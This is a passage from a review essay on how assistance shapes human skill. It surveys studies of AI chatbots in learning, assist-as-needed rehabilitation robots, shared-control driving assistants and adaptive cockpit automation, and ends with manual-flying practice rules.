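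Across all the groups with AI, people who asked for more answers did worse on the test. A ten-percentage-point increase in requests for answers was associated with 32% lower odds of solving a test problem. This is only a correlation, and people who started out less confident about fractions both asked for more answers and scored lower. The estimate adjusts for confidence but not for actual skill, which the experiment did not measure beforehand.

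### Charging for help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) charged a small fee for help with puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone in the first and final rounds, and some could request help in the 20-minute middle round. Participants earned 15 cents for each puzzle they solved in the middle round, and each request cost either 1.5 or 2.7 cents. A simulated AI responded to each request by revealing the correct position of one object, so the experiment is about the price of help and not about chatbots as such.

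Wu and colleagues randomly assigned the price of help, so differences between the groups can show its effect. The 43 people offered cheap help made 6.67 requests on average, and the 39 offered expensive help made 3.33. The difference is large, but people varied so widely that it was statistically significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test at the 10% level). In the final round, all groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those never offered help and 87 for those offered expensive help. Cheap help therefore seems to have left people slower, and the small price increase may have been enough to avoid this.

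The link between asking for help and later performance is weaker evidence, because people chose whether to ask. Those who requested help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the final round, and those who did not placed 3.86. People who find the puzzles hard probably ask more, which could explain the gap. Once Wu and colleagues took initial ability into account, the number of requests no longer predicted improvement. The share of time that people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help did predict it slightly. People also chose how long to try before asking, but the result suggests that learners can ask often and still improve if they try first.

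The experiment also reproduced the measurement problem in Ellen's bill records. When Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle round to predict how they would do alone, the predictions were too high for those who had used help and too low for those who had not.

### Limiting the help or informing the learner

The companies behind the main chatbots have mostly tried to solve the problem by limiting what the chatbots give learners. ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode all favour guiding questions over finished solutions. The Turkish trial is good evidence that limits of this kind can prevent harm, but Maier and colleagues cite two studies that found drawbacks. Myung and colleagues studied school pupils learning to write in English as a foreign language, and found that withholding direct answers discouraged weaker students and made them more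 dependent on the system. Kapoor and colleagues found that students may get around the limits to reach the full answer.

A guiding question is of little use to a beginner who doesn't know enough to answer it. A student who is stuck and has a deadline can also leave the study mode or open another chatbot. Designers still face the assistance dilemma, but students can now overrule their decisions about how much help to give.

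Limits don't have to discourage weaker learners, though. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students that barred its AI from giving answers and had it focus on strategy and reflection. The programme reportedly helped the students manage their own learning. This suggests that what a student gets in place of the answer matters, although it doesn't show that the students would do better on a test without AI.

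Feedback avoids some of these drawbacks because the full answer remains available. It also suits a general assistant better, since the same person may want to learn one thing and just finish another. Maier and colleagues suggest that an assistant could point out that it has just solved the user's fifth problem of the same kind that week, name the step the user hasn't been practising, and offer a few exercises on it. In Ellen's first year of handling the bills, the assistant might mention that it has checked the account balance before every payment this month and ask whether she would like to do the next check herself.

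People can ignore feedback. Liu and colleagues are also sceptical of measures aimed at users in general, including chatbots that teach by asking questions. They call these measures "band-aids" because users are still tempted to ask for the answer. They want developers to design AI systems for what people can do without them as well as for immediate satisfaction. None of these trials compared a limited chatbot with feedback on an unrestricted one, so there is no direct evidence on which works better. Maier's assistant was a compromise that gave guidance first and the answer on request, and this default may have helped as much as the feedback did. It looks like a sensible starting point for adults who can say what they want to learn. Young beginners may need firmer limits, along with worked examples for when they are stuck.

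AI help can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no help while they worked on algebra or statistics. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group without help, although the learning gains of the two groups given hints did not differ significantly. Maier and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Kestin and colleagues in which students learned more from an AI tutor designed around good teaching practice than from active learning in class.

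In both studies, as in the Taipei and GRE experiments with AI tutors, the designers decided what kind of help learners would get. The comparison also matters, because a chatbot can more easily outperform no help at all than the textbook, notes and teacher's lesson that the Turkish students without a chatbot had. For programming, an earlier meta-analysis by Maier and others found that generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on learning.

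### From one session to years of use

In nearly all the experiments with harmful results, participants took the unassisted test within about an hour of getting help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours, or whether it would grow or shrink with daily use. A drop of six points after a quarter of an hour might disappear by the next morning, once the advantage of having just practised wears off, or it might grow if people used to quick answers practise less and less. The Turkish trial ran over a semester, but each exam immediately followed the practice it tested.

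Longer studies give some reason for concern. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework later remembered less. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports on a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which used records from a large learning platform and found that students retained less as they shifted work to AI. Those records are observational, so other changes in how students worked could have contributed. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant relationship between a study's length and the size of the effect. That is mildly reassuring, but it applies only to the study lengths researchers have tried.

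People's responses to AI help could change over years in ways a short experiment can't show. Feedback can interrupt a habit nine times in one sitting, but people may eventually start dismissing it without reading it. They may also get better at asking for help, or decide that a skill is not worth keeping. How much a lost skill matters depends on how often help is unavailable, and in the experiments, researchers always removed it at the end.

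The people in these trials were also learning something new or practising something they had learned at school, so the results are weak evidence about whether experts lose skills they use at work. Studies of doctors provide better evidence on that question. To learn how years of using an assistant affect people's skills, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different assistant designs, test them without the assistant every few months, and repeat some of the tests after a period of practice without AI to see whether any drop was temporary.

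## Shared control that teaches while it assists

In shared control, a machine combines its own inputs with a person's to control one device. A car may correct its driver's steering, or a robot may help to lift a weak arm. The person's own work is harder to distinguish here than when a chatbot gives an answer, because the help arrives in the middle of a movement and the person feels only the combined result. Designers who want the person to improve also cannot withdraw help as freely as a tutor can, since a mistake can mean a crash or a fall.

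### Robots that assist as needed

In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) recalls that engineers began building robots for movement therapy around 1990. The typical user of these robots has an arm or leg weakened by a stroke. Such patients fit neither version of Ellen's story, because illness caused their loss but practice may restore some of the limb's use.

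A therapist usually supports the limb just enough for the patient to complete a movement. This help makes practice safer, allows more repetitions, and keeps patients trying. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) quotes a stroke patient who asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?"

Assist-as-needed robots try to automate the therapist's judgement. Many adjust their help after each attempt with a rule of this form:

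next assistance = *f* × current assistance + *g* × error

The forgetting factor *f* is the share of its current help that the robot carries over to the next attempt, and *g* sets how strongly it responds to mistakes. Suppose a robot helps a patient raise a hand to a target, and the error is how many centimetres short the hand falls. The robot starts with 10 newtons of lift, about the weight of a litre of water, and adds one newton per centimetre of error. The table compares *f* = 0.8 with *f* = 1, using the same invented errors for both.

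| Attempt | Hand falls short by | Assistance if *f* = 0.8 | Assistance if *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cm | 10.0 N | 10 N |
| 2 | 1 cm | 12.0 N | 14 N |
| 3 | 0 cm | 10.6 N | 15 N |
| 4 | 0 cm | 8.5 N | 15 N |
| 5 | 3 cm | 6.8 N | 15 N |
| 6 | 0 cm | 8.4 N | 18 N |
| 7 | – | 6.7 N | 18 N |

After the first attempt, the robot with *f* = 0.8 keeps 8 of its 10 newtons and adds 4 for the error. When the patient succeeds, it drops a fifth of its help. With *f* = 1 it keeps everything it has added, so a patient who succeeds faces no new challenge. (In reality, the extra help would probably have prevented the error on the fifth attempt.)

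This rule doesn't need an estimate of what the patient can do alone, because each small withdrawal of help is a partial test of that. It also restores help if the patient gets worse, whatever the cause. The drawback is that the testing never stops. If a patient's assistance settled at 10 newtons, the hand would have to fall 2 cm short every time, because the robot keeps removing a fifth of its force and only a continuing error restores it. These repeated shortfalls are acceptable for someone who is recovering, but they don't benefit someone who cannot improve.

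### Why patients slacken

How fast the help should fade depends on how fast the person eases off. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007) worked this out for walking in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*. They looked for the robot that would minimise a weighted sum of the squared error in step height and the square of the robot's force. To predict the next error, they used a model in which people also follow a rule with a forgetting factor. When the error is small, a person's muscles produce only a fraction of the extra force they produced on the previous step. This fraction averaged 0.76 in earlier measurements of ten people.

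The calculation leads to a rule like the one above, with an extra term for the force the person has to overcome. It also gives a value for the robot's forgetting factor:

*f* = human forgetting factor / (1 + λ*K*²)

Here *K* is the stiffness of the leg and λ is the weight on the robot's force. Emken and colleagues used 3.0 newtons per centimetre for *K* and 0.1 for λ, which makes *f* about 0.76/1.9, or 0.40. Since the denominator is greater than 1 for any positive λ, the robot must always reduce its force faster than the person does.

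For example, if two people carrying a table both relax a little whenever it feels steady, the one who relaxes more slowly ends up with most of the weight. After five steps without error, a person with a factor of 0.76 would be down to 25% of their original force. A robot with a factor of 0.9 would still be supplying 59% of its original force, but one with a factor of 0.4 would be supplying only 1%. By this standard, the 0.8 listed in the table would be slightly too slow for the average walker, though people varied widely and arm movements may have a different factor.

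Emken and colleagues tested the prediction on ten healthy adults on a treadmill. To imitate an impairment, a robot pushed one leg upwards as it swung forward, with a force of about 6% of body weight. People stepped too high at first and then learned to press down against the push. In another round, the robot also helped by cancelling part of the push. The experimenters tested what people had learned by switching off all the forces without warning, which would make anyone who had learned to press down step too low.

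With help, people made much smaller errors at the start, but in the first version the help never faded completely because the robot responded to natural variation in step height as if it were a mistake. After the team had the robot ignore errors within three standard deviations of the person's usual step, the help faded to zero, and people learned about as much as they had without it. When four participants walked with *f* set to 0.90, the robot ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the participants learned significantly less.

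Reinkensmeyer calls this response slacking and defines it as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when errors are small. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe people with partial spinal cord injuries who used 60% less energy when a stiff robot guided their walking than when therapists helped them by hand. In another study, stroke patients let a robot do most of the work of lifting their arm. After engineers gave the robot a forgetting factor, the patients worked harder, and their movements became only slightly less accurate.

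Less effort probably also means less recovery. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which the patients who slackened more made smaller gains. This correlation may not be causal, since patients with more severe injuries might both slacken more and recover less.

The treadmill experiment is only a rough guide to rehabilitation. Healthy people adapt to a push within tens of steps, whereas patients need months and may have spasms, fatigue or poor sensation in the limb. Emken and colleagues also point out that assistance can slow adaptation because it exposes people to the full difficulty only gradually. In earlier work, briefly exaggerating people's errors made them adapt faster. The case for assistance is therefore strongest where large errors are dangerous or discouraging.

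### Whether patients recover better

The largest trial described here, *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)* (Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues, 2019), had disappointing results. It randomly assigned 770 British stroke patients to robot training, enhanced therapy with a human therapist, or usual care. The first two groups had 45-minute sessions three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of usual care. After three months, 44% of the robot group had a worthwhile improvement in arm function, compared with 50% for enhanced therapy and 42% for usual care. None of these differences was statistically significant. Robot training reduced some impairments but did not improve patients' ability to do everyday activities.

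That trial compared whole programmes, so it gives little evidence about the effect of the robot's physical help alone. In *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026) looked for trials in which the groups trained similarly except for whether, how much or how the robot assisted. They found 13 trials and could combine the results of nine, which included 272 stroke survivors. Patients who received the experimental form of assistance improved by 0.425 standard deviations more than the others, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.007 to 0.858. Two small trials with very large effects account for much of the average, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

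The average also mixes different questions, since some trials compared help with no help and others compared two kinds of help. For the question of fading, the individual trials are more informative:

- **Assist-as-needed or constant guidance:** In a trial of 38 people by Cho and Song, patients with assist-as-needed training gained 4 points on a 66-point impairment scale, and those with constant guidance gained 2. A trial of 14 people with spinal cord injuries found no significant difference between assist-as-needed and a fixed form of help that patients triggered themselves.
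- **Gradual withdrawal:** Among 14 stroke patients whose arms a robot held up, those whose support decreased over eight weeks gained more strength and reach than those who kept full support.
- **High or low assistance:** Thirty patients practised finger movements with enough help to succeed either 82% or 55% of the time. They gained 2.7 and 2.2 points, which is no clear difference. High assistance seemed to help motivation, especially in people with more severe impairments.
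- **All or half of the sessions:** In a trial of 13 people with a hand robot, patients who had help in every session gained 9.1 points, and those who had it in only half gained 5.8.

The first two results favour fading, but the last suggests that help can be withdrawn too early. A patient who can barely open a hand may get little practice from a session without help. At the other extreme, Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot that did nothing to prevent slacking, and the other used a robot that moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive.

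### Blending and misplaced credit

In driving, a common form of shared control is blending, which takes a weighted average of what an expert system would do and what the learner does:

combined action = α × expert's action + (1 − α) × learner's action

The weight α is the level of assistance, from 0 (the learner alone) to 1 (the expert alone). When actions cannot be averaged, such as which engine to fire, the formula instead mixes the learner's and the expert's probabilities for each choice.

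Suppose α is 0.8 and a bend calls for steering 10 degrees to the left, but the learner steers 10 degrees to the right. The car then steers 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 degrees to the left. That is only 4 degrees off, even though the learner was off by 20, so the car probably gets round the bend. A learner who doesn't know how much the machine contributed will naturally conclude that steering to the right worked.

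Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, found that people misjudge their control in this way. They asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. The dot responded after a delay of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 seconds. In half the trials, the computer ignored many of the key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. The students knew the dot might respond late or escape their control, but not that the computer would help.

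At the two longer delays, students reached the square faster with help and felt more in control, even though the computer was ignoring some of their commands. At the shortest delay, help improved neither their speed nor their feeling of control. This suggests that people judged their control largely by how well the task was going. Wen and colleagues also cite work by Metcalfe and Greene in which people's sense of control followed their performance even when they knew that outside factors had improved it.

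The illusion has limits. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse to a target. Their sense of control, measured indirectly, held up under mild assistance but fell under medium and high assistance. Neither experiment tested learning. They make it plausible that blended control in a car teaches bad habits, but whether learners notice the help may depend on how strong it is.

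### Steering learners towards useful difficulty

An assistant can limit this problem by letting some mistakes through. Bragg and Brunskill proposed such a method in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020) and tested it on tasks that included flight control. Their assistant compares the total reward it expects after the learner's action with what it expects after the best action. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the assistant may override the learner, and it is more likely to do so when the difference is larger. For example, it would let a learner driver brake slightly late and experience the consequences, but would probably override one who steered at a wall.

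To do this, the assistant needs an accurate value for every action in every situation, which is hard to get for a task like racing. It also waits for the learner to make a mistake. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead guides the learner into situations that should provide good practice. In the earlier *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), by several of the same researchers, a car identified which driving skills a student had mastered and then helped with harder ones.

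The newer method draws on Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. It scores each state, meaning a particular combination of position, direction and speed, by its learnability:

learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

Suppose a student who enters a bend too wide typically earns 60 points from there on without help and 90 with it. The gap of 30 suggests that there is something to learn. On a straight road, the student might earn 95 without help and 97 with it. In a skid that even the assistant can rarely correct, the student might earn 5 without help and 8 with it. The straight road is too easy and the skid too hard, so their gaps are small. The system then rescales the gaps to values between 0 and 1.

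Next, the assistant considers several short routes from the car's current position. It scores each route by a weighted sum of its average learnability and its expected task reward, takes the first action of the highest-scoring route, and later plans again. With weights of 0.5 each, a safe route with a learnability of 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 would score 0.5. A wider route with a learnability of 0.75 and a reward of 0.7 would score 0.725, so the assistant would guide the student along the wider route.

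Finally, the assistant helps less in the states it has chosen for practice. It multiplies α by (1 − learnability), so a normal α of 0.8 would fall to 0.2 where learnability is 0.75, but only to 0.72 where learnability is 0.1. Students therefore do most of the steering where they have most to learn, and can see what their own actions do.

The method defines learnability as the gap between a person's performance with and without the machine's help, but the person cannot always learn to do what the machine adds. In the example of Ellen's bills, this gap grew from 17 points to 44 as her unassisted performance fell. Letting her do more makes sense if the fall came from lack of practice. But if it came from Alzheimer's disease, the method would still rate her bills as more learnable than ever and withdraw help just as she lost the ability to manage without it. The method was designed for learners,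 so a long-term assistant would need other evidence that practice was working.

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated students, programs that learned by trial and error to land a spacecraft. After 300 attempts, students trained with the method landed better on their own than those trained with blending, Bragg and Brunskill's rule, another form of shared control, or no help. They also crashed much less during training than the students without help. People don't necessarily learn as these programs do, so the studies with human drivers matter more.

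### Two driving studies

Each study recruited 30 people, mostly university students, and divided them evenly among three groups. One group practised with the new method, one with blending at α = 0.8 and one alone. The studies measured how well everyone drove without help before and after practice.

In the racing study, participants drove two laps of a simulated track alone, two in their practice condition, and two more alone. Lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with blending. During practice, drivers using the new method had less than half as many collisions as those practising alone, and about as many as those using blending. They also improved significantly more than the self-practice group in smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving.

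But the people who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than those who used the new method. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the people who practised alone may have fixated on speed and neglected other parts of good driving. Even so, the task was to complete the lap as quickly as possible, and unassisted practice improved lap times the most, though it led to more crashes. Those crashes were harmless in a simulator, but on a real track the safer method would be easier to justify.

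In the parking study, participants made two attempts alone, four in their practice condition, and then four more alone, two from the usual starting angle and two from a new one. The new method produced larger average gains than either alternative, but the strong statistical evidence came mainly from the new angle, where the gain was more than seven times that of blending. This could mean that people had learned a strategy they could transfer, and some described learning where to turn the wheel. During practice, drivers using the method had significantly fewer collisions than those practising alone, but more than those using blending.

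The large multiples could reflect only a modest gain in the other group if the blending group barely improved. A gain of seven seconds, for example, is seven times a gain of one second. The gain for the new angle is also calculated from attempts at one angle before practice and a different angle afterwards, so it doesn't measure how much anyone improved at the new angle. The comparison between groups is still fair because every group faced the same change, but with ten people in each group, a few unusual drivers could shift the averages.

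Blending at 0.8 was also hard to beat on safety but easy to beat on learning, since the machine supplied most of the steering. In the spacecraft simulation, the team had used an α of only 0.1, because higher values reduced what students could do alone and didn't improve the assisted landings. Neither driving study tested blending with an α that fell over time, as the help from a rehabilitation robot does. The new method changes both where people practise and how much help they get there, so fading the help alone might have produced some of the same gain.

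The driving studies also left out a part of the method used in the simulation, where the system updated its estimates of learnability as each student improved. Srivastava and colleagues instead estimated learnability beforehand from other people (50 recorded drives by novices for racing, and 272 parking attempts by 17 novices) and kept it fixed for the hour. The racing system could respond to a driver's position and speed, but it couldn't adjust when that driver had already mastered the bend. The results therefore support choosing practice situations that are useful to novices in general, but they don't test whether the system can follow one person's progress, which an assistant would have to do over months or years.

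Participants practiced for only two laps or four parking attempts and took the final test in the same session. Srivastava and colleagues leave long-term retention to future work. They present the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but the human studies measured how much people gained in an hour, not whether experienced drivers kept their skill after months of assistance.

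## Cockpit automation that hands tasks back to the pilot

Airline pilots already know how to fly, so the concern is that they will lose skill and attention. On a typical flight, the autopilot and flight computer do most of the work while the pilots watch for problems. Since the 1970s, engineers have proposed automation that takes over tasks and gives them back as conditions change. Much of the resulting research is about keeping pilots alert from minute to minute, and there is less evidence on how to preserve their skills over a career.

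### How adaptive automation arose

Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, quotes a 1989 statement by the Air Transport Association of America, which represented the airlines. According to the association, designers in the 1970s and early 1980s thought it right to automate as much as possible because they expected this to make flying safer and less work. The association thought that many of these benefits had materialised, but that accidents and incidents had cast doubt on the assumption that more automation was always better. Some systems reduced the workload in cruise, when it was already low, and increased it during the descent, when the co-pilot might have to reprogram the flight computer instead of looking out for other planes.

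The engineer William Rouse suggested in 1977 that people and computers could share tasks flexibly. He later argued that a machine should help more when the person's performance would otherwise become unacceptable. He thought the machine would often have to start the change itself, because by then the person would be too busy to ask. The US Navy took up this idea for combat aircraft, and *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from the research that followed.

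*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) contrasts adaptive automation with two older approaches. Static automation, such as an ordinary autopilot, does the same share of the work until the pilot switches it off. Adaptable automation lets the pilot raise or lower the level of assistance. Adaptive automation changes the level on its own, using information about the pilot or the flight.

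### What triggers a change

An adaptive system needs a trigger, which is an event or measurement that makes it change its level of assistance. The table summarises the main kinds of trigger, based on the accounts by Morrison and Prinzel.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A hostile aircraft appears, and the system starts defensive measures | It ignores how well the pilot is coping |
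| The operator's state | Brain activity suggests that the pilot's attention has dropped | The measurements may not reflect attention or workload accurately |
| Performance | The pilot's errors exceed a limit | It responds only after performance has dropped |
| A model or schedule | The pilot gets a task back after 40 minutes, because people usually monitor badly by then | It ignores how this particular pilot is doing |

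Designers also have to stop the system from switching too often. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the American nuclear regulator, describes a system that changes its level of automation whenever performance crosses a set value. If performance hovers around that value, control could pass back and forth every few seconds. The geometry tutor avoided a similar problem by withdrawing help at one threshold and restoring it at a lower one. A minimum time between changes would also work.

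However, a low score doesn't show whether the system should do more or less. A pilot may miss a warning because five other things need attention, in which case the automation should take over some of the work. But a pilot may also miss it because the automation has done everything for an hour and the pilot has stopped looking. Then it may be better to give some work back. This is a short-term version of the problem with Ellen's bills.

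### Ten minutes of manual control

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether giving a task back would restore people's attention. In three 30-minute sessions, participants in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants had to catch.

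In the middle of the second session, one group had to watch the engines without automation for ten minutes. Participants in a second group had to do so only if they had been detecting too few failures. Both groups then went back to using the automation, while a control group used it throughout. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes, but after the manual period the first two groups detected significantly more than before.

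A 1993 paper in Morrison's collection, by the same three researchers and a colleague, gives detection rates for an experiment of the same design with 18 people who were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes, the groups detected an average of about 35% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. After the ten minutes of manual control, the adaptive groups' average was about 62%.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which attention lapsed quickly. Non-pilots detected more than 75% of malfunctions when they watched the engines without automation, but only about 32% of those that the automation missed. The difference was apparent after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots did better but showed the same pattern, with detection falling from about 70% to 55%. In a further test, pilots who had a manual period also did better afterwards than pilots who had none.

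Another paper in the collection reports that the adaptive groups detected about 60% of failures just after the manual period, compared with roughly 30% for the control group, but that this advantage then shrank. When the researchers gave a new group of non-pilots two manual periods instead of one, detection stayed above its initial level for longer. They suggest that designers could decide how good the monitoring has to be and then schedule manual periods often enough to maintain that level.

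The scheduled and performance-based returns worked about equally well, but this is weak evidence about which trigger is better. According to one of the 1993 papers, participants in the performance-based group had to take over if they had detected less than 57% of failures. They detected about 35% on average, so most of them probably had the same ten manual minutes as the scheduled group. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from doing the task by hand. The control group had no comparable interruption, and a reminder that the automation could fail might have had some of the same effect.

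More importantly, the experiment tested attention, not whether people keep a skill. Participants could already spot malfunctions when they had to, and ten minutes of doing so made them look more carefully for a while. A person who has lost a skill would probably need much more practice to recover it.

### Who should change the level of assistance

The main argument for letting the machine decide is that people may not ask for help when they need it. O'Hara and Higgins point out that requesting automation is an extra task that comes when the operator is already busy, so operators sometimes skip it. Tiredness may have a similar effect. In an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, also in Morrison's collection, fatigued participants used the available automation less even though their performance was getting worse.

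The main argument against adaptive automation is that it could weaken the authority pilots need to keep the flight safe, which is their responsibility. Prinzel quotes Billings and Woods, two prominent researchers on cockpit automation, who in 1994 called it "a potentially serious threat" to that authority. An unexpected change can also confuse or distract the pilot, who may not know which tasks the machine is now doing.

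Hilburn and colleagues compared the two approaches in another experiment from the 1993 collection. In some sessions, participants chose when to hand the tracking task to the automation, which then did it for two minutes. In other sessions, the computer made the changes, following the pattern another participant had chosen, so that their number and timing were the same in both conditions. A warning appeared before each change the computer made.

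In the preliminary results, people did slightly worse after automation under both arrangements, but the decline was smaller when they had chosen the changes themselves. Performance also got worse as the number of changes rose, with participants making between three and ten per 20-minute session. In an earlier experiment, in which control changed only every ten minutes, people did no worse when they returned to manual work. Frequent changes may therefore be harmful even if each one looks reasonable when it happens.

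Performance triggers can also be stressful. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which automation that took over after a drop in performance sometimes made people feel more anxious, tired and overloaded than automation triggered by events or by the operators themselves. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation worked more actively and were more self-confident than people with purely adaptive automation. But when stress was low, Sauer and colleagues found no clear advantage for any arrangement in how well people did the main task.

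People may experience such a takeover as a punishment for their mistakes. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about losing control whenever they falter, and may resent the takeover if they could have corrected a small error themselves. Similarly, if Ellen's assistant took over the bills every time she missed one, she might become anxious about paying them herself and stop trying, even if she could still learn from the mistake.

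As a compromise, the system can act by default but let the operator overrule it. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* compares this approach with fixed, adaptive and adaptable automation on a simulated robotic arm, and reports that the approach improved performance. O'Hara and Higgins cite Inagaki and Sheridan, who suggest that operators may accept a system that does what they have failed to do, but may object to one that stops them from doing what they want. For example, a pilot might welcome an automatic climb away from a mountain but resist a system that blocked a deliberate turn.

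### Good results, but little evidence on skill

Johnson's meta-analysis covers 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 that compared automation that changes with fixed automation or manual work. The average benefits, in standard deviations, were about 0.35 for task performance, 0.30 for safety and the handling of failures, 0.50 for workload and 0.40 for trust.

These figures are approximate. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be surprising if each had been calculated precisely. The paper gives no effect sizes for the individual studies, so readers cannot check the averages. It also counts automation that users change themselves as adaptive, so the averages don't show whether the person or the machine should make the change. Johnson reports that triggers based on the operator's state had the largest benefits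 and those based on performance had the smallest and least consistent, but gives no separate estimates for each type.

The most important result for a long-term assistant is that none of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two tested people on the manual task afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation, possibly because the machine had done the critical parts of the work.

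Other publications claim more than this evidence supports. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* states that several studies have shown benefits of adaptive automation, including maintaining skills. One study it cites, the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, measured how many failures people detected over 90 minutes of simulated flight. Regular manual work plausibly preserves skill, but researchers would have to follow pilots for months or years to find out how much manual work they need.

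### Which flying skills fade

Studies of working pilots can at least show which skills are weak after years of automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew with different amounts of automation while the researchers recorded errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

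Pilots retained their hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills better than the thinking skills the job requires. During the final approach, no pilot made a significant altitude error in either hand-flying condition, and speed errors were rare. They had more trouble with the busy work of abandoning a landing and climbing away. There, they made speed errors on 12 of 32 assignments in one hand-flying condition and 2 of 32 in the other, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which condition was worse.

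The pilots found it much harder to navigate without the flight computer. They struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next, although 15 of the 16 could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a radio beacon. Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

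Casner and colleagues also introduced faulty instruments and secretly disabled the system that would normally warn the pilots about them. Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what it was or avoided the consequences:

- **Altimeter:** All 16 pilots remarked on the problem, but only 11 checked the other instruments, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.
- **Heading indicator:** Fifteen remarked on the problem, but only nine diagnosed it, and six strayed from their assigned heading.
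- **Airspeed:** Fifteen eventually diagnosed the problem, but 15 also let the plane slow down until it triggered a stall warning. Half of the pilots had four or more warnings before they resolved the situation.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With full automation, their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep these skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't. But with 16 pilots and no random assignment, it is also possible that less able navigators are more easily distracted.

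Another important limitation is that the study did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. Stronger evidence of forgetting comes from a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, described by Casner and colleagues. The researchers trained pilots to a good standard, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' ability to handle the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills declined significantly.

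Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) seems to contradict the finding that hand-flying skill lasts. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand using the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the radio beams to the runway less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

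The two results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle on the instrument reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged the deviations. A pilot who let the needle drift halfway across would have made no error in the first study but scored poorly in the second. Casner and colleagues also had too few pilots to detect a modest effect of practice, and only two of those pilots said they ever flew with all the automation off.

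The studies suggest that hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but usually stays within safe limits, while navigation and diagnosis are more likely to fail badly. The evidence on hand-flying is better, because the larger study, Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots, did not test navigation or diagnosis. That study was also not randomised, so it cannot completely separate the effect of practice from other differences between the two groups.

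These results matter for deciding which tasks to hand back to pilots. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot for practice but left on the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They practiced steering by hand while the automation still worked out what the plane should do.

### Rules on manual flying practice

Aviation regulators have long recognised that skills fade, but their basic limits concern time away from flying. Casner and colleagues report that under the American rules in 2014, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still fly in good visibility without passengers. The limit was six months for flights that rely on instruments. Casner and colleagues think the early research on forgetting influenced this stricter limit, because instrument flying depends more on the thinking skills that fade quickly.

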